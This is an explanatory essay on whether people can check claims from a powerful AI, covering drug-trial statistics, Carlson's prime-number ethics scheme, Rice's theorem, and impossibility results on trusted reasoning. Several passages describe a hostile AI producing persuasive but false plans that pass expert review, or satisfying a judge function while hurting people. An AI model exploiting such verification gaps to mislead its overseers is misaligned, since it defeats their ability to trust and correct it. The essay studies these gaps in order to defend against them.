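We need the trial because the claim is causal, and we can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but ruling out a small harm takes a very large number of people. If one patient in 100 would suffer serious harm in a year without the drug, the trial needs roughly 170,000 people in each group to pass a harmless drug 90% of the time and a drug at the limit only 5% of the time. Rarer harms are even easier to miss. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that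 a trial in which 3,000 people take it will have no cases.

People can save time by measuring something they expect to go along with safety instead of safety itself. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then counted deaths instead of heartbeats and found that the drugs were killing patients. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

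Even a trial that counts deaths covers only the people who joined it, and only while it lasts. Applying the result of a one-year trial to a patient who takes the drug for 20 years means trusting that nothing new happens in the remaining 19. The AI might offer a detailed argument that nothing will, but the argument would rest on a model of the human body, which somebody would also have to check. We saw that Lean can't confirm that a formal theorem states what mathematicians meant. The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is much wider for a drug, because the terms involved lack definitions as widely agreed as that of a prime number.

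### Looking right and being right

Ernest Davis objected to one of Aaronson's own examples, the location of the Ark of the Covenant, the chest that according to the Bible held the Ten Commandments. Davis asked how people who dug where the genie told them and found remains could verify that these were the Ark. Investigators can identify a sunken aircraft by comparing its serial numbers with the maker's records. To identify the Ark, they would have to rely mostly on the biblical description, but historians want to find the Ark partly to learn how accurate the Bible is. Aaronson imagines archaeologists opening it and finding statues of pagan gods. That would be a more important discovery than stone tablets, but it would make it harder to justify identifying the chest as the Ark.

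Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised a more general problem. He imagined asking the genie for a plan to solve climate change that people will expect to work. The genie could satisfy that request with any plan that convinces them, even if it wouldn't work. He thought that asking for the design of a fusion power plant would be more precise, but that people would still be poor judges of the answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million possible plans would work. If experts would approve 99% of those plans and 1% of the rest, they would approve 99 good plans and about 10,000 bad ones. If the genie picks at random from the plans they would approve, its plan has about a 1% chance of working. The chance may be even lower if the genie looks for the plan they will approve most enthusiastically, because it can claim greater benefits for a plan that doesn't have to work.

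To pass a factoring challenge, even a prover that cares only about being accepted has to find the factors. But when the check accepts some false claims, a more powerful prover is also better at finding false claims that pass. So experts who judge ordinary plans well may do badly with plans from an agent that has searched for flaws they would miss.

Stephens-Davidowitz considered two remedies. People could keep asking for a plan that seems better than the last one, but that is a search for the most persuasive plan. Or they could take a plan and ask whether any argument would convince them that it is terrible. This second approach is close to debate and would expose some bad plans, but it would also lead people to reject some good ones if a clever enough critic can make anything sound terrible. He suspected that a hostile genie would be far more likely to lead people to dystopia than to utopia.

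Another reader wanted to ask the genie what to say to person X to convince them of Y. Aaronson's rules allow this question, because the reader can try the answer on X and see whether it works. But a genie that can answer the question for any X and Y could also convince the verifier that a bad plan is good.

Drake Thomas tried to find a relation for values. He would ask which ideas about well-being people would reach after long and careful reflection, then check whether a panel of thoughtful people finds the genie's answer convincing and whether anyone can argue them out of it. Requiring the answer to survive counter-arguments is better than holding a single vote. But if the panel can't agree, Thomas suggests narrowing it to people who share more of the questioner's basic values. The result then depends on who is on the panel, as it did when two judges gave different rulings.

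### Ethics as prime numbers

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, tries to bring an AI system's behaviour within reach of number theory. The proposal describes the system that controls behaviour as a set of axioms and rules, or as a tree of steps, and gives each one a prime number. Multiplying the primes along a path through the tree gives a number for the behaviour. In Carlson's example, a robot follows a path through steps numbered 2, 3, 3 and 31, and 31 stands for the question "Is task ethical?" The behaviour's number is

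2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558

A verifier can divide 558 by 31, get exactly 18, and conclude that the path includes the ethical test. It could check randomly chosen behaviours this way. Carlson suggests using interactive proofs to reduce the chance of error to as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The division shows that the robot asked the question, but not whether it got the right answer. Carlson treats the inside of each step as a black box, and concedes that people currently can't describe ethical axioms precisely in general. The tiny error probability holds only if the axioms are right.

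The arithmetic also has two flaws. Multiplication loses the order of the steps, so a robot that acted first and asked about ethics afterwards would have the same number as one that asked first. Carlson notes the loss and considers it irrelevant to testing whether a number is prime, but the order matters for the safety of people near the robot. Carlson also counts a behaviour as permitted if its number shares a factor with the axioms and rules. Suppose 47, the first prime that the example doesn't use, stood for "push the human". The number 2 × 47 = 94 shares the factor 2 with a listed step, so the behaviour would count as permitted. Requiring every prime factor to be on the list would fix this, but the verifier would still have to trust that the number describes what the robot does.

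Carlson defines value alignment as agents dealing with one another only through voluntary, non-fraudulent transactions. This definition is less precise than it sounds, because courts can spend years deciding whether a single contract was voluntary or fraudulent. Where nobody can define safety, Carlson falls back on testing the system against published lists of dangerous behaviour. This testing doesn't need the primes, and Carlson accepts that it would reduce the risk without proving safety.

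### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even when an agent is a program and we have its code, we may not be able to check its claims about its own aims. Replacing "I want to help you" with "this program never enters any of the states on this list" makes the claim exact, but there is still no general method for checking claims of this kind.

The post *design implement and verify* describes how to turn any program T into a second program that takes two numbers, a and b, and runs T for a steps. If T has stopped by then, the second program returns a + b − 1, and otherwise it returns a + b. It therefore adds correctly for all inputs exactly when T never stops. So a checker that could determine whether any given program adds correctly could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

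*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, generalizes this. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Rice's theorem only rules out procedures that must work for every program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can prove things about particular programs. They can also answer questions with a time limit. The Alignment Forum page *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program stops within five steps, which can be checked by running it for five steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that Rice's theorem doesn't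 in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is "moral" or "contained".

The theorem also allows an AI system to write a program and attach a formal proof that the program never enters a listed state, and a proof checker can confirm the proof. This method is incomplete, because for any fixed set of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. A verifier that accepts only proven programs will therefore reject some safe ones, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

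The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is much more pessimistic. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system, but argues that a truly general system will rewrite itself. By the same reasoning as in Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether the system will still be safe after its next change. Only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour could then remain certified as safe. But designers could require a proof with every change and reject any change without one. Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. They are, but a system that has to reject some safe improvements might still be extremely capable.

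### Accurate, trusted and human-level

People might hope to avoid checking altogether once a system has earned their trust. A theorem from the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) sets a limit on this. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define their terms strictly:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
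- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. For any system A that judges whether programs always stop, they build a program G. Its input is a program P together with a record of A at work. If the record really shows A concluding that P always stops, G runs P on this same input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately. The argument then goes like this:

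1. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to stop.
2. An accurate A can never conclude that G always stops. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of that conclusion. G would then have to return a different answer from its own, which is impossible.
3. People who trust A can use step 1 to prove that G always stops. They have solved a problem that A can't.

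Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the new system has a new G. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for other properties, including whether a program enters states that people have defined as harmful. In a version with a time limit, however long, some question has a short proof but takes A nearly the full time to answer.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the people's proof depends on assuming that A is accurate, and under these definitions they can trust a system that isn't. If A is wrong about even one program, G may run forever, and their proof no longer holds. G is also an odd program that nobody would need in practice, and the paper acknowledges that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem doesn't affect a verifier who multiplies the factors or checks the proof, because that verifier never assumes that the prover is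 accurate.

### Asking for less

People can often get a useful, checkable claim by giving up part of the original. The agent can replace "there is no wreck in this ocean" with "no ship longer than 50 metres lies in this square of the seabed", which a sonar survey can check. It can replace "this plan is good for people" with "this new bus route will cost less than £10 million and cut the average journey by five minutes". Both bus claims could be true of a bad plan, for example if the route goes through a hospital garden. But with the journey time settled, the people affected can argue about the garden instead.

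Testers may be able to check a claim's consequences even when they can't check the claim directly. For example, an agent with a new theory of a disease should be able to predict which patients will respond to an existing drug. Testers should ask for predictions that would probably fail if the theory were wrong.

A passed challenge can also justify working on a claim that takes years to check. One of Aaronson's readers proposed asking the genie for a text whose hash is all zeros under three different functions, and publishing it. Experts would then take the genie's hint about P versus NP seriously, and one of them might spend fifteen years turning it into a proof. This is a better use of the agent's reputation than believing the hint outright, because the proof must be valid regardless of that reputation.

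People can check some claims by waiting. The same reader suggested submitting the genie's poems to a publisher under a pen name and reading what critics say five years later. Waiting works well for poems, and fairly well for a drug that doctors can stop prescribing. It doesn't help with a plan that people can't undo, because they learn the outcome only after carrying out the plan.

The most ambitious reply is to restrict what the agent hands over to code that can be verified. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark says that if a researcher found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer. An AI system could also write code for us to verify, and nobody would need to know its aims if the proof covered everything the code can do.

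*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the whole system from parts with proven properties and making sure that it always stops. In principle, people could then check every possible input, but there would usually be far too many, so the paper also proposes a filter. A *judge function* evaluates each output, and the system replaces any output it rejects with a safe dummy answer, so the final outputs are certain to satisfy the judge.

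Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function already exists, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Engineers can make a good attempt at defining it for the rocket, because the rocket has to reach the station without going too fast or running out of fuel. For a plan that is supposed to be good for people, they would have to write down what "good" means. The filter would block every plan that broke their definition, but a powerful enough model could still find plans that satisfied it and hurt people.
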